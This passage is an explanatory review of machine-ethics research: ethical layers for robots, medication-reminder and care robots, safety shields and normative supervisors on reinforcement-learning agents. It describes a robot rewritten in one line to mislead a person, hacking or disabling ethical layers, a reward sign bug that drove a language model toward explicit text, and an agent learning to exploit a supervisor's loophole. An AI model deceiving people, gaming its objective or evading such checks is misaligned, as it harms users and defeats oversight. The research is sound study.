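- S_p, if S_p is 0.75 or less.

Suppose the person is walking to table A, which is dangerous, and has ordered the robot to go to table B, which is safe and far away. The table gives the scores for three of the robot's options, with and without the order.

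| Robot's action | Person's final distance from A | Robot's final distance from A | D with the order | D without an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 0 m | Over 1 m | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Block the path 1 m before A | 1.5 m | 1 m | **0.25** | **1.00** |
| Stand at A | 0.5 m | 0 m | −0.67 | 0.08 |

Blocking the path has the highest score in both columns, so the robot disobeys the order and stops the person. This works only if the 0.75 in the first line of the rule is a multiplier. If the rule subtracted it, blocking the path would score 1 − 1 − 0.75, or −0.75, and the robot would go to B while the person walked into danger.

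The result also depends on when the layer may intervene. In the 2017 paper, it may do so only if the best action scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Here the lead is only 0.17, so under this rule the robot would have carried on to B. An earlier version, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), compares the best action with the worst, which gives a gap of 0.92. When Vanderelst and Winfield tried this case, the robot stopped the person, so it probably used the earlier comparison.

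### Four experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield ran the same code in four situations, changing only the robots' goals and orders and which table was dangerous.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its goal is dangerous table B. The person stands still and gives no order. | Went to A instead |
| Obedience | The same, but the person orders it to B. | Went to B |
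| Human safety | The person walks to dangerous table A while the robot heads for B. | Stopped the person, then went to B |
| Safety against an order | The same, but the person orders the robot to B. | Stopped the person, then went to B |

The 2016 version adds a control for the last experiment. When table A was safe and B was dangerous, the robot let the person walk and went to B as ordered, so it disobeyed only when the person needed help.

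The 2017 paper plots five trials for each of the first three experiments and gives no number for the fourth. Even if all five trials of an experiment succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Nallur notes that checking a robot's ethics takes expensive and careful experiments, which may explain why there were so few trials.

The proxy also made the robot's task easy. It turned its head towards its goal, which showed where it was going, and it walked in a straight line, matching the model's assumption. Its top speed was 3 centimetres per second, compared with 8 for the robot. A person at an ordinary walking pace would cross the arena in two or three seconds, enough time for only two or three cycles of the layer. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the designers specified which table was dangerous.

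The experiments therefore show that one formula can reproduce the order of the three laws in four staged cases. Vanderelst and Winfield claim little more, and they don't recommend the laws for practical use. Dennis and Fisher, who also tested a layer based on the laws, refer to the laws' "obvious shortcomings".

### A helper in a guessing game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, who hides a ball under one of several cups. Her robot, Walter, has X-ray vision and points out the right cup. In the laboratory version, a NAO robot stood in for the woman. It chose between two buttons on the floor and pressed one by walking onto it. The experimenters told the helper robot which button was correct.

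The helper could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. Its layer assumed that the woman would go wherever it pointed, and the experimenters had programmed the proxy to do so. The layer used the same sigmoid as before, but d was now the distance from the incorrect button. With S_p for the woman's score and S_r for the robot's, the three versions of the evaluation rule were:

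- **Ethical:** D = S_p
- **Competitive:** D = S_r
- **Aggressive:** D = −S_p

Only this line changed between versions. The effect depended on which button the woman approached first:

| Version | She starts towards the correct button | She starts towards the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Robot does nothing and she wins | Robot points to the correct button, and she switches and wins |
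| Competitive | Robot takes the correct button and blocks her | Robot takes the correct button and she loses |
| Aggressive | Robot points to the incorrect button, and she switches and loses | Robot does nothing and she loses |

The paper plots three trials for each of the six cases. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming require the same predictions. To warn the woman off the incorrect button, the robot has to know where she is heading and how she will respond to a hint, and it can use that knowledge to mislead her. They argue that the better robots understand people's weaknesses and desires, the more harm a one-line change like this could do. The proxy could not stop trusting Walter after a few losses, as a real player might.

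### The case for regulation, and against building them

Vanderelst and Winfield's conclusion about misuse became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2018. In the 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they still recommend building ethical robots, provided that laws and other governance prevent their abuse. In the 2018 version, they seriously doubt that designers should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

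Vanderelst and Winfield first worry that a dishonest manufacturer could add subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers. They see no technical remedy and compare it to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. They also worry about settings that a user or technician could change, by mistake or on purpose, and recommend that robots have none. In their 2016 architecture paper, they had listed adjustable ethics as an advantage of a separate layer, because different users might prefer different settings.

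They consider hacking the most serious risk. An attacker might change the rules in a whole fleet of cars at once. Any car can be hacked, but they argue that a robot whose behaviour depends on a few explicit rules is "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack". The robot could defend against this by verifying its rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed the check would shut down. In the 2018 version, it would carry on without its ethical rules, so an attacker could remove the layer just by making the check fail.

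The experiments do not test the claim about hacking, because the people who changed the line already had full access to the code. An attacker with that much access could probably also rewrite the motor commands on any robot. But the comparison with trained controllers gives the claim some support. An evaluation rule that engineers can easily inspect is also easy for an intruder to change, whereas a finished trained controller has no penalty term left to reverse, so an attacker would have to retrain or replace it.

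The danger is not yet practical. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) says that there are no ethical robots in the real world and probably won't be for some years. He considers ethical rules for the people who make and use robots much more pressing.

### The objective inside the layer

The guessing game also supports the conclusion, which Vanderelst and Winfield do not draw, that moving caution from training into a separate layer moves the opportunity to misspecify it there too. The layer maximises a hand-written score, as training does, and the formula for that score can be wrong even without an attacker.

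The 2017 evaluation rule already has such a fault. Suppose the person is so near table A that the robot can stop them only by standing at the table. Without an order, stopping them scores 0.08, the same as letting them reach the table. If the robot is ordered to go to B, stopping the person scores −0.67 and going to B scores 0.08, so the robot obeys and leaves the person in danger. Asimov's first law requires a rescue in both cases. The fault arises because, once the person is safe, the score depends only on the robot's safety and the order. The 2016 rule kept the person's safety in the score, so the robot would have rescued them both times.

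The robot's behavior is just as sensitive to the weight on the command term. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.75, blocking the person's path in the earlier example would score 0 and obeying would score 0.08, so the robot would put obedience before human safety. If it were below about 0.46, the robot in the obedience experiment would refuse to go to the dangerous table. In these cases, the robot respects the order of the three laws only if the weight is between about 0.46 and 0.92, and a designer could not derive that range from the wording of the laws.

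The guessing game's score is also a stand-in for the designers' aim, which was for the woman to press the correct button. It rewards her distance from the incorrect one. If the robot could hold her a metre away from the incorrect button, she would score 0.999 without playing, almost the same as for winning. The score worked because the robot could point, and pointing scored slightly higher.

A layer has an advantage over training here, because it chooses among a handful of actions that its designers can list. Evolution tested far more behaviours for the parking car, so it had more chances to find a loophole. But the advantage shrinks as layers become more capable. The 2016 architecture paper proposes that the evaluation module guide a search for new actions when no existing action is good enough. That search could find better rescues, but it could also find actions that score well only by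 exploiting a loophole.

### A sign error in a language model

Any objective can be reversed, so the minus sign in the guessing game may seem to show nothing specific to ethical layers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an accident that supports this objection. The researchers were using human ratings to train a language model to continue text in a positive tone. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

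This would usually have produced gibberish. But the training objective also contained a penalty for straying too far from natural language, and the bug reversed the sign of that term too. The model therefore kept writing fluently while training pushed it toward the lowest possible human ratings. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

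The objection is right that explicit ethics is not the only approach that can be reversed. A single mistake can also reverse a training objective, as thoroughly as in the case of the aggressive robot. The two approaches may differ in how easily people can find the error.

Writing the rule explicitly in readable code did not help Ziegler and colleagues notice that its sign was reversed, even though the resulting behaviour was not subtle. They suggest that the raters needed something like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any rater could have halted the training. A robot with an ethical layer would benefit from the same arrangement.

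Once someone suspects a fault, the ethical layer is easier to examine than a trained model. In the guessing game, the faulty line is in the program that runs the robot. A model checker could test the property "never choose an action that is predicted to be worse for the person than another available action", and the aggressive rule would fail at once. In the language model, the error had spread through the weights, so an engineer would have had to go back to the training code to find the minus sign. The layer is also quicker to repair. The robot could help again on the layer's next cycle, about a second after someone corrected the line, while a model that has learned from a reversed reward has to be retrained or replaced with an earlier copy.

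Explicit numbers also let outsiders find mistakes. In the 2016 architecture paper, the robot treats the person as standing still below 0.05 metres per second, but the proxy's top speed was 0.03. With that threshold, the robot would never have considered blocking anyone's path. The figure was probably a misprint, because the robot did block the proxy, and the 2017 paper gives 0.005. A careful reader could catch this error by comparing the threshold with the top speed, but could not check the weights of a neural network that way.

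But inspecting the rule would not have helped if the experimenters had accidentally told the ethical robot that the losing button was the winning one. The robot would have pointed the woman to the losing button every time, and only someone who watched the game and knew the right answer from another source could have caught the mistake.

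## Care robots that remind patients to take medicine

Asimov's laws put human safety before obedience, so a robot that followed them strictly would never accept a patient's refusal to take his medicine. If obedience came first, the robot would stand by while a confused patient skipped his insulin. A veto doesn't help much here, because it works best when one option is clearly wrong. Pressing the patient protects his health but reduces his freedom to make his own decisions, while leaving him alone preserves that freedom but puts his health at risk. The robot has to judge when pressure is justified and how much.

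### A principle learned from example cases

Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built what they believe was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Their *Scientific American* article "Robot Be Good" describes the robot's three duties: to see that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent harm from missed doses, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. Reminding the patient too often, or reporting him too soon, violates the third duty.

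None of these duties is absolute. The Andersons follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm has done the right thing, for example. But Ross's theory doesn't say which duty is stronger in a given case, so the Andersons used machine learning to find out:

1. People describe example cases by giving each duty a number for how far an action satisfies or violates it.
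2. Ethicists judge the right action in each case. The Andersons use only cases on which ethicists agree.
3. A learning program searches for a general rule, written as logic, that fits those judgements. The technique is called inductive logic programming.
4. The designers put the finished rule into the robot, which applies it to new cases.

Three invented cases show how the third step works. The numbers are the levels of each duty if the robot accepts the patient's refusal.

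| Refused medicine | Preventing harm | Providing benefit | Ethicists' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | 0 | −1 | Accept the refusal |
| Antibiotic for an infection | −1 | −1 | Challenge it |
| Drug that would greatly ease arthritis | 0 | −2 | Challenge it |

One rule that fits all three cases is to challenge the patient's decision if accepting it would allow any harm or lose a large benefit. The Andersons' program learned essentially this principle from their own cases. Without the arthritis case, it could have learned to challenge only when there was a risk of harm, and the robot would then have let the arthritis patient go without the drug.

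The Andersons installed the principle in a NAO robot, which can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to him and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to be lost. The robot uses these figures to update the levels of the three duties as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to waiting under the principle, and it notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

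How long the patient can refuse medicine therefore depends on the overseer's estimates. Suppose a doctor enters a maximum harm of 2 after eight hours. If the robot assumes that harm builds up steadily, the harm level reaches 1 after four hours. If a more anxious doctor enters four hours for the same drug, the level reaches 1 after two hours, even though the principle hasn't changed.

### Choosing among six actions

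The Andersons also designed a version for a care home, with seven duties and six possible actions. Their slides, which Internet2 (2017) posted online, give the duty values at one moment, apparently when a reminder is due. The table leaves out three duties because their values are 0 for every action. The last column, which is not in the slides, shows the sum of the values.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy | Sum |
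|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Remind** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Under the principle, the robot gives the reminder. Adding up the scores would not have settled the choice, because reminding, charging and seeking a task all total −1. Reminding scores two points higher than the other two on commitments, but two points lower than charging on readiness and two points lower than seeking a task on doing good. At these levels, the principle therefore puts a promised reminder ahead of both a full battery and a chance to be useful elsewhere. Warning the patient or notifying the overseer would reduce the patient's autonomy and still leave the reminder undone.

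Surprisingly, reminding a patient to take his medicine scores −1 for doing him good, the same as charging the battery. The designers presumably counted the benefit of the reminder under commitments. That may be a sensible way to avoid counting it twice, but they made this choice by hand, and a program that learns from these numbers has no way to check it.

### Learned, but still readable

This design falls between a trained objective and a hand-written rule. People's judgements also shaped the REvolve cars, but those judgements ended up in the weights of a neural network. The Andersons' program turned its examples into a one-sentence principle, so a doctor who has never programmed a robot can read it and object. The program learns the principle before the robot goes to work, so the principle doesn't change while patients are relying on it.

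Readers can use that sentence to find problems. Amanda Sharkey quotes an earlier principle, produced by the Andersons' method, that allowed health-care workers to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment only if the decision was not fully autonomous. The robot's principle has no such condition, so the robot may press a patient who fully understands the risks and has decided not to take the medicine. A reminder may be a mild enough intrusion to justify the difference, but an email to the patient's doctor is more intrusive.

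The Andersons call their results preliminary, and their article describes a demonstration but reports no trial with patients. They also say that machines should not make autonomous decisions when ethicists disagree. That policy is difficult for a reminder robot to follow, because if ethicists disagree about whether to report a missed dose, the robot can hand the decision to a person only by telling that person about it.

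### A mediator for patients with Parkinson's disease

Medicine can also cause friction between patients and their caregivers. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face, so an upset patient may look blank or indifferent to his caregiver. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted Arkin's military governor for a robot that sits with the two of them and steps in when the conversation goes wrong. The military version could only permit or block an attack, but the new one produces actions, and doing nothing is one of the choices that must be justified.

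The robot has six rules. Four are prohibitions, which apply when the patient yells, swears, interrupts or stays silent for too long. The other two are obligations, which require that the patient stay until the end of the session and that everyone be safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes and reacts if he later exceeds it by a set amount for long enough. A pressure sensor in the seat detects whether he has left. For each rule, the robot has a small set of words and gestures it can respond with. An angry patient might hear "Let's calm down now", while a quiet one might hear a joke. If a response doesn't work, the robot stops using it.

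Shim and Arkin took the rules from clinical literature. One source for the anger rules was a manual on intensive outpatient treatment for substance abuse, an odd fit for a conversation between a man with Parkinson's and his wife. An occupational therapist with expertise in Parkinson's reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's responses should not blame patients. The therapist also asked that safety take priority over every other rule and that the robot consider each patient's medical history. Shim and Arkin changed the system accordingly.

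The rule about silence could still lead the robot to mistake a symptom for withdrawal, because Parkinson's often weakens the voice as well as the face. The robot was supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. The rule about staying has no exception for a competent adult who wants to leave, and autonomy, one of the Andersons' three duties, is not among the six rules. When Arkin and colleagues described the military governor, they expected healthcare to need a deeper kind of reasoning than the laws of war, but these six are simple if-then rules with a fixed order of priority.

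To evaluate the robot, the researchers filmed four acted scenes in which it intervened. According to the project's page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they showed the films to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports that participants considered the safety rule the most appropriate and essential. Their answers also suggested that the robot might be wrong to focus on changing the patient's behaviour. In the films it always spoke to the patient and never to the caregiver. The same review favours a subtler robot that leaves the caregiver to resolve the problem.

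That criticism concerns the design of the rules. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin gave the example of a patient and caregiver yelling at each other. But under the 2015 rule, the robot measures only the patient's voice, so if a caregiver shouted at a silent patient, the robot would eventually ask the patient why he wasn't talking.

Nallur credits the robot with putting the patient's safety first and responding to several events at once. The films can support both claims, but not whether the robot preserves anyone's dignity, because the people in them were acting and the viewers were not yet patients. Arkin told Weng that he hoped to work with patients in the final year of the grant.

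### A robot with an adjustable character

People also disagree about how far a robot should go, and different care homes may want different things. Draper (2017) found that participants in focus groups about care robots often prioritized autonomy over other values, except in certain cases involving safety. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, therefore built an ethical layer that a care home could adjust. They took the idea from virtue ethics, which judges people by their character and holds that they learn to act well by observing good examples.

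In their simulation, a resident tells the robot that he has heard its reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report him to a care worker, record the missed dose and leave him alone, or remind him again. Its layer has four parts:

- Two fixed rules tell the robot to obey the resident and to report him if he acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.
- A calculator scores each action for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. Following his instructions scores 1 for autonomy, recording the missed dose 0.5 and reporting him −0.7. Each further reminder scores 0.1 lower than the one before, so the seventh is as bad for autonomy as a report.
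- A store of example cases contains the opinions of an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience. The layer looks up the three most similar cases.
- Three settings define the robot's character: how much it values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

The robot may break a fixed rule only if the expert's cases support doing so and its character allows it. If the cases favour leaving the resident alone to respect his autonomy, the robot then checks that the wellbeing score is at least (C − 10)/10, where C is its wellbeing setting. This limit is −0.2 when C is 8 and −0.8 when C is 2. The risk must also be at most (e^(R/4.17) − 1)/10, where R is the risk setting. That limit is 0 when R is 0, about 0.23 when R is 5 and 1 when R is 10.

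Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six cases. The medicine had a low, medium or high impact (their examples are a painkiller, blood-pressure tablets and insulin), and the resident had previously missed either no doses or two. He never took the medicine, however often the robot asked. Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1, completely unacceptable, to 5, highly acceptable. The characters differed most over the low-impact medicine:

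| Robot's character | No doses missed before | Ratings | Two doses missed before | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, accepts very little risk | Keeps reminding him | 3, 3 | Keeps reminding him | 3, 3 |
| Values autonomy, accepts high risk | Reminds him again, then records the dose | 4, 5 | Records the dose sooner | 4, 4 |
| Moderate on all three | Reminds him again, then records the dose | 4, 4 | Keeps reminding him | 3, 2 |
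| Values wellbeing, accepts high risk | Reminds him again, then reports him | 4, 3 | Reports him the first time | 3, 4 |

All four robots reported the resident as soon as he broke his promise if the medicine was insulin or if he had already missed two doses of the blood-pressure tablets. In those situations, the expert's cases matched the fixed rule, so no robot was allowed to break the rule, whatever its character.

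The first robot in the table is meant to respect autonomy, yet it keeps reminding a man about a painkiller indefinitely, because recording the dose and leaving him alone carried more risk than its settings allowed. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that this is not ideal but defend it as predictable. A care home manager choosing the settings probably would not predict it from the words "high autonomy, very low risk".

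Of the 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher, and the average was 4.1. Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings are a weaker measure of right and wrong than they seem, and a robot could score well by being consistently overbearing. In the case of the blood-pressure tablets with two missed doses, all four robots did the same thing, but one ethicist gave the two autonomy-minded robots 3 and the wellbeing-minded robot 5. The ethicist explained that the first two should have acted more in character, even against the expert's opinion.

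The scoring also treats a missed dose as the resident's choice, so recording it and doing nothing more counts in favour of his autonomy. But many people need reminders because they forget, and if this resident forgot, the robot is respecting a decision he never made. Ramanayake and Nallur say that they simplified the scenario and that the system is not ready for real use. They also found that no combination of settings would make the robot strict about a painkiller and relaxed about blood-pressure tablets, though a care home might want that for a resident recovering from surgery.

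### Should robots make these decisions at all?

Amanda Sharkey argues that robots should not make moral decisions in areas such as care. In her account, moral competence matters in situations that are ambiguous, have no single correct answer and require an understanding of the people involved. She examined robots programmed to behave well and attempts to train such behaviour, and found that both worked only in narrow domains. Her main example of training is a simulated agent that learned from crowdsourced stories to obtain a drug legitimately instead of stealing it from the pharmacy. Researchers still had to choose the scenario and decide how the rewards worked.

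She also doubts that more development will close the gap. Current robots have no living bodies and feel no pain, and she takes seriously the view that human morality grew out of both. She accepts that nobody can prove robots will remain this limited. But since people stay responsible for what their robots do, she thinks they should decide now which roles robots should not have. She thinks calling a machine "ethical" makes that harder because it encourages people to hand over decisions. She suggests describing the Andersons' work more plainly as work on patient reminders.

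The Andersons could accept that description and still defend the robot. People usually build machines for limited jobs, so a reminder robot doesn't need to answer every ethical question. The Andersons argue that ethicists can agree on most of the cases that come up in one job, even if they will never agree on a complete theory of ethics. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat each other.

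The simulations give this reply some support in high-stakes cases. Both ethicists rated every robot 4 or 5 in the two insulin cases, and a short principle would have been enough to handle those cases correctly. They agreed less about the painkiller, where a robot is most likely to annoy someone for little benefit. The Parkinson's mediator is better evidence for Sharkey, because its task was broader and more social and its rules left out half of the people in the conversation.

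Sharkey wrote before robots could use large language models, which follow a conversation far better than the systems she examined, so her evidence is dated in that respect. Her doubts about whether a robot understands a patient's situation still apply to the reminder robots here. A patient who hasn't taken his tablet may have forgotten it, felt dizzy after the last one or decided to stop treatment. He needs a reminder in the first case, a doctor in the second and perhaps to be left alone in the third. A robot that checks only whether he took the tablet cannot distinguish these cases, and none of these experiments tested a robot that could.

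## Explicit limits placed over learned controllers

The studies of reminder robots did not compare an ethical layer with a controller trained to be considerate, and Wahby and Hamann left a similar comparison for future work on their parking car. Reinforcement learning researchers have come closer to making this comparison, because they can run the same agent with a penalty, a separate layer, both or neither. Most of their tests use grid worlds and video games, so the results are better evidence of how the two designs work together than of how safe a robot would be near people.

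### How a shield plans ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields from earlier work on other software to enforce a formal specification on a learning agent. Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". They also supply an abstract model of the surroundings, which lists what could happen after each action but not how likely it is.

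A program then treats the problem as a game in which the robot chooses actions and the surroundings respond in the worst possible way. It finds every state from which the robot can keep to the specification forever, whatever happens. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is one of those states. In one example, a valve lets up to two litres per second into a 100-litre water tank. The shield won't let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add six litres.

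The same reasoning works on an invented example in which a robot drives along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with stairs at square 6. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 squares per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and it then moves forward at the new speed. The specification is that the robot never reaches the stairs.

The program works backwards from the fall. On square 5 at speed 2, even braking leaves the robot with a speed of 1, which takes it onto the stairs. That state is already lost, although the robot is still on solid floor. From every other combination of square and speed, the robot can stop in time. For a robot on square 3 at speed 1, the shield therefore gives these answers:

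| Action | Next square and speed | Can it still stop? | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Square 5, speed 2 | No | Blocks |
| Keep speed | Square 4, speed 1 | Yes | Permits |
| Brake | Square 3, speed 0 | Yes | Permits |

A check that looked only one step ahead would let the robot speed up, because square 5 is not dangerous in itself.

The guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the floor is wet, and the robot brakes on square 4 at speed 2 but slides on without slowing down. It falls, even though the shield permitted every action. With a model that allowed for one failed attempt to brake, the shield would have slowed the robot earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model.

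### How a learner comes to rely on its shield

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Engineers can add the second kind during or after training. If they add it during training, they have to decide what reward the learner should receive for an action the shield replaced.

Suppose the robot on square 3 chooses to speed up and the shield makes it keep its speed instead. If the learner receives the ordinary reward for reaching square 4, it credits that reward to speeding up. It may then keep choosing to speed up there, which does no harm while the shield is in place but sends the robot down the stairs if someone removes the shield. A learner given only lists of safe actions has a similar gap, because it gets no data on the actions left off the lists.

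Designers can instead penalise the learner each time the shield overrules it. The learner can then find out that speeding up is a bad choice without ever falling. But it may not learn this in every situation, so Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that replaces the learner's actions has to stay on after training, whether or not the learner was penalised. The penalty also seems to have made learning harder in one of their grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent. The only learner that found the best route there received no penalty for being overruled. It ranked three actions at each step, so that the shield could use the second or third if it rejected the first.

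Alshiekh and colleagues also tested learners that had a penalty but no shield. A simulated car learning to drive around a block was still hitting walls at the end of training. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world with bombs, a shielded robot reached the top score, but a robot with large penalties and no shield did not. The parking car's scores also fell under heavy crash penalties.

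The grid-world comparison favoured the shield because the shield had an exact model of the grid, while the other robots had to discover the walls by hitting them. Engineers could give a warehouse robot a fairly good map of the shelves, but they have no exact model of what the people there will do.

### A rule against eating ghosts

Temporal logic suits simple safety limits. Legal and ethical rules are harder to express in it because they have exceptions and sometimes include duties that apply only after someone has broken another rule. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues therefore built an ethical layer around a logic designed for obligations and permissions. They tested it on an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man.

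Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts are temporarily scared, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor enforces a "vegan" rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. At each step, the supervisor receives the characters' positions and the available moves. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, works out which moves are forbidden, and the learned controller picks the best remaining move.

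Even this short rule needed hand-written definitions. The designers had to specify, for example, that moving within reach of a scared ghost counts as eating it, since the ghost might step into the same square. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which rebuilt the supervisor with different reasoning software, also forbids Pac-Man from standing still where a scared ghost could walk into it.

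In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 games for each version of the rules. Every game used the same kind of controller, which had learned that eating ghosts earns reward.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | About 1,740 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
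| Vegan, and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan rule reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about 98 per cent and hardly changed how often Pac-Man won. The average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which were the points for the uneaten ghosts.

A controller with no supervisor and no penalty did nearly as well. Its inputs did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learned to avoid them all. It ate about 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and averaged 1,208 points. Its good behaviour was a side effect of self-protection and would probably disappear if its inputs were improved.

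Adding a limit to a finished controller can make it fail, as the two stricter sets of rules show. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, but the controller had learned to play without a ban on them. When the supervisor blocked the controller's preferred move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost caught it. In the strictest version, the forbidden areas also contained food that Pac-Man had to eat to win, so the rules made winning impossible.

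The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions under the vegan rule, but 97 milliseconds in the slowest case. That delay is acceptable in a game, but a robot moving at one metre per second would travel almost 10 centimetres in that time.

### When every action breaks a rule

Most of the 43 ghosts died because Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts and every available move could count as eating one. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it counts the rules that the move would satisfy and subtracts the rules it would violate:

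score = rules applied − rules defeated.

The ethical layer permits the move with the highest score, and if several moves tie, the learned controller chooses among them. The layer also saves a report of the situation, which designers can use to revise the rules. This calculation took 46 milliseconds on average.

Counting broken rules is a poor measure of harm when some rules matter more than others. Suppose a robot can either injure someone, which breaks one rule, or make a loud noise and block a door, which breaks two. If nothing else differs, a robot that minimises the count would injure the person. Splitting a rule in two would also double its weight, even if the meaning stayed the same.

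*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) partly addresses this problem. Its layer first keeps the actions with the fewest violations and can then choose among them by a ranking of values, such as safety before duty. Because the count comes first, the layer would still choose an action with one breach of a safety rule over an action with two breaches of duty. It can also explain a choice by listing the facts, rules and violations behind each alternative.

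They tested it on a simulated taxi that has to take a passenger to a destination, but must head for safety if a hurricane arrives. Over 100 episodes, the average number of times the taxi failed to do so when required fell from 7 to 0. The share of passengers it delivered also fell, from 98 to 55 per cent, partly because it sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out. This counts as a failure by the usual measure of a taxi's performance, though many passengers would prefer a delay to driving through a hurricane.

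A supervisor may also change what an agent learns. In another Pac-Man test, once the character had been forced to eat one ghost, the rules allowed it to eat any number of others. The agent broke the rules 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra points taught it to get trapped more often. That would be a serious loophole in a layer that excuses unavoidable violations, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between 55 violations and the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain vegan rule could easily be chance.

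### The same agent with a penalty, a supervisor or both

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) provides the most direct comparison. It tests a Pac-Man agent with no restraint, with a penalty during training, with the supervisor during play, and with both the penalty and the supervisor. In the small game, which had a 5 by 3 grid and one ghost, the agent trained on 9,000 games. In the large game, which had a bigger maze and two ghosts, it used a simpler learning method and trained on 300 games. Each result covers 1,000 test games.

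| Version | Small game: won | Score | Ghosts eaten | Large game: won | Score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5% | 442 | 851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Penalty | 82.0% | 434 | 142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the small game, the supervisor prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play. With the penalty instead, the agent won more often but still ate 142 ghosts. The agent trained with the penalty and run under the supervisor won most often and scored highest, with only one violation, when Pac-Man ran into a ghost at the moment he ate the power pellet. Neufeld compares the supervised agent to a car that learns a road is private only when it reaches the entrance and has to turn back. Training with the penalty lets the agent plan a permitted route from the start,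 and the supervisor catches the remaining mistakes.

The result is less clear in the large game. The penalty alone led to slightly fewer violations than the supervisor alone (34 compared with 43), and Neufeld suggests that the trained agent had learned to avoid getting trapped. But the difference could be chance. The combination had the fewest violations, although its lead over the penalty alone is also uncertain. Neufeld doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs, so another run might have changed the order.

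In the experiment, the supervisor's theorem prover also decided when the agent received a penalty in training, so both methods used the same hand-written definition of eating a ghost. An error in that definition would have affected both in the same way. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of applying a rule during training, during play or both, and does not test an explicit rule against a penalty that designers chose by intuition.

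Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which behaviour best avoids violations, because multiplying every penalty by ten still leaves the same behaviour with the smallest total. But when a learner adds game points and penalties together, its designers must still choose a λ, the weight given to harm, that is large enough to put the rule first.

The objectives can also be ranked instead of added, so that the agent considers points only when choosing among the most compliant actions. In the small game, ranking produced the same results as adding. In the large game, Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it could never eat a ghost.

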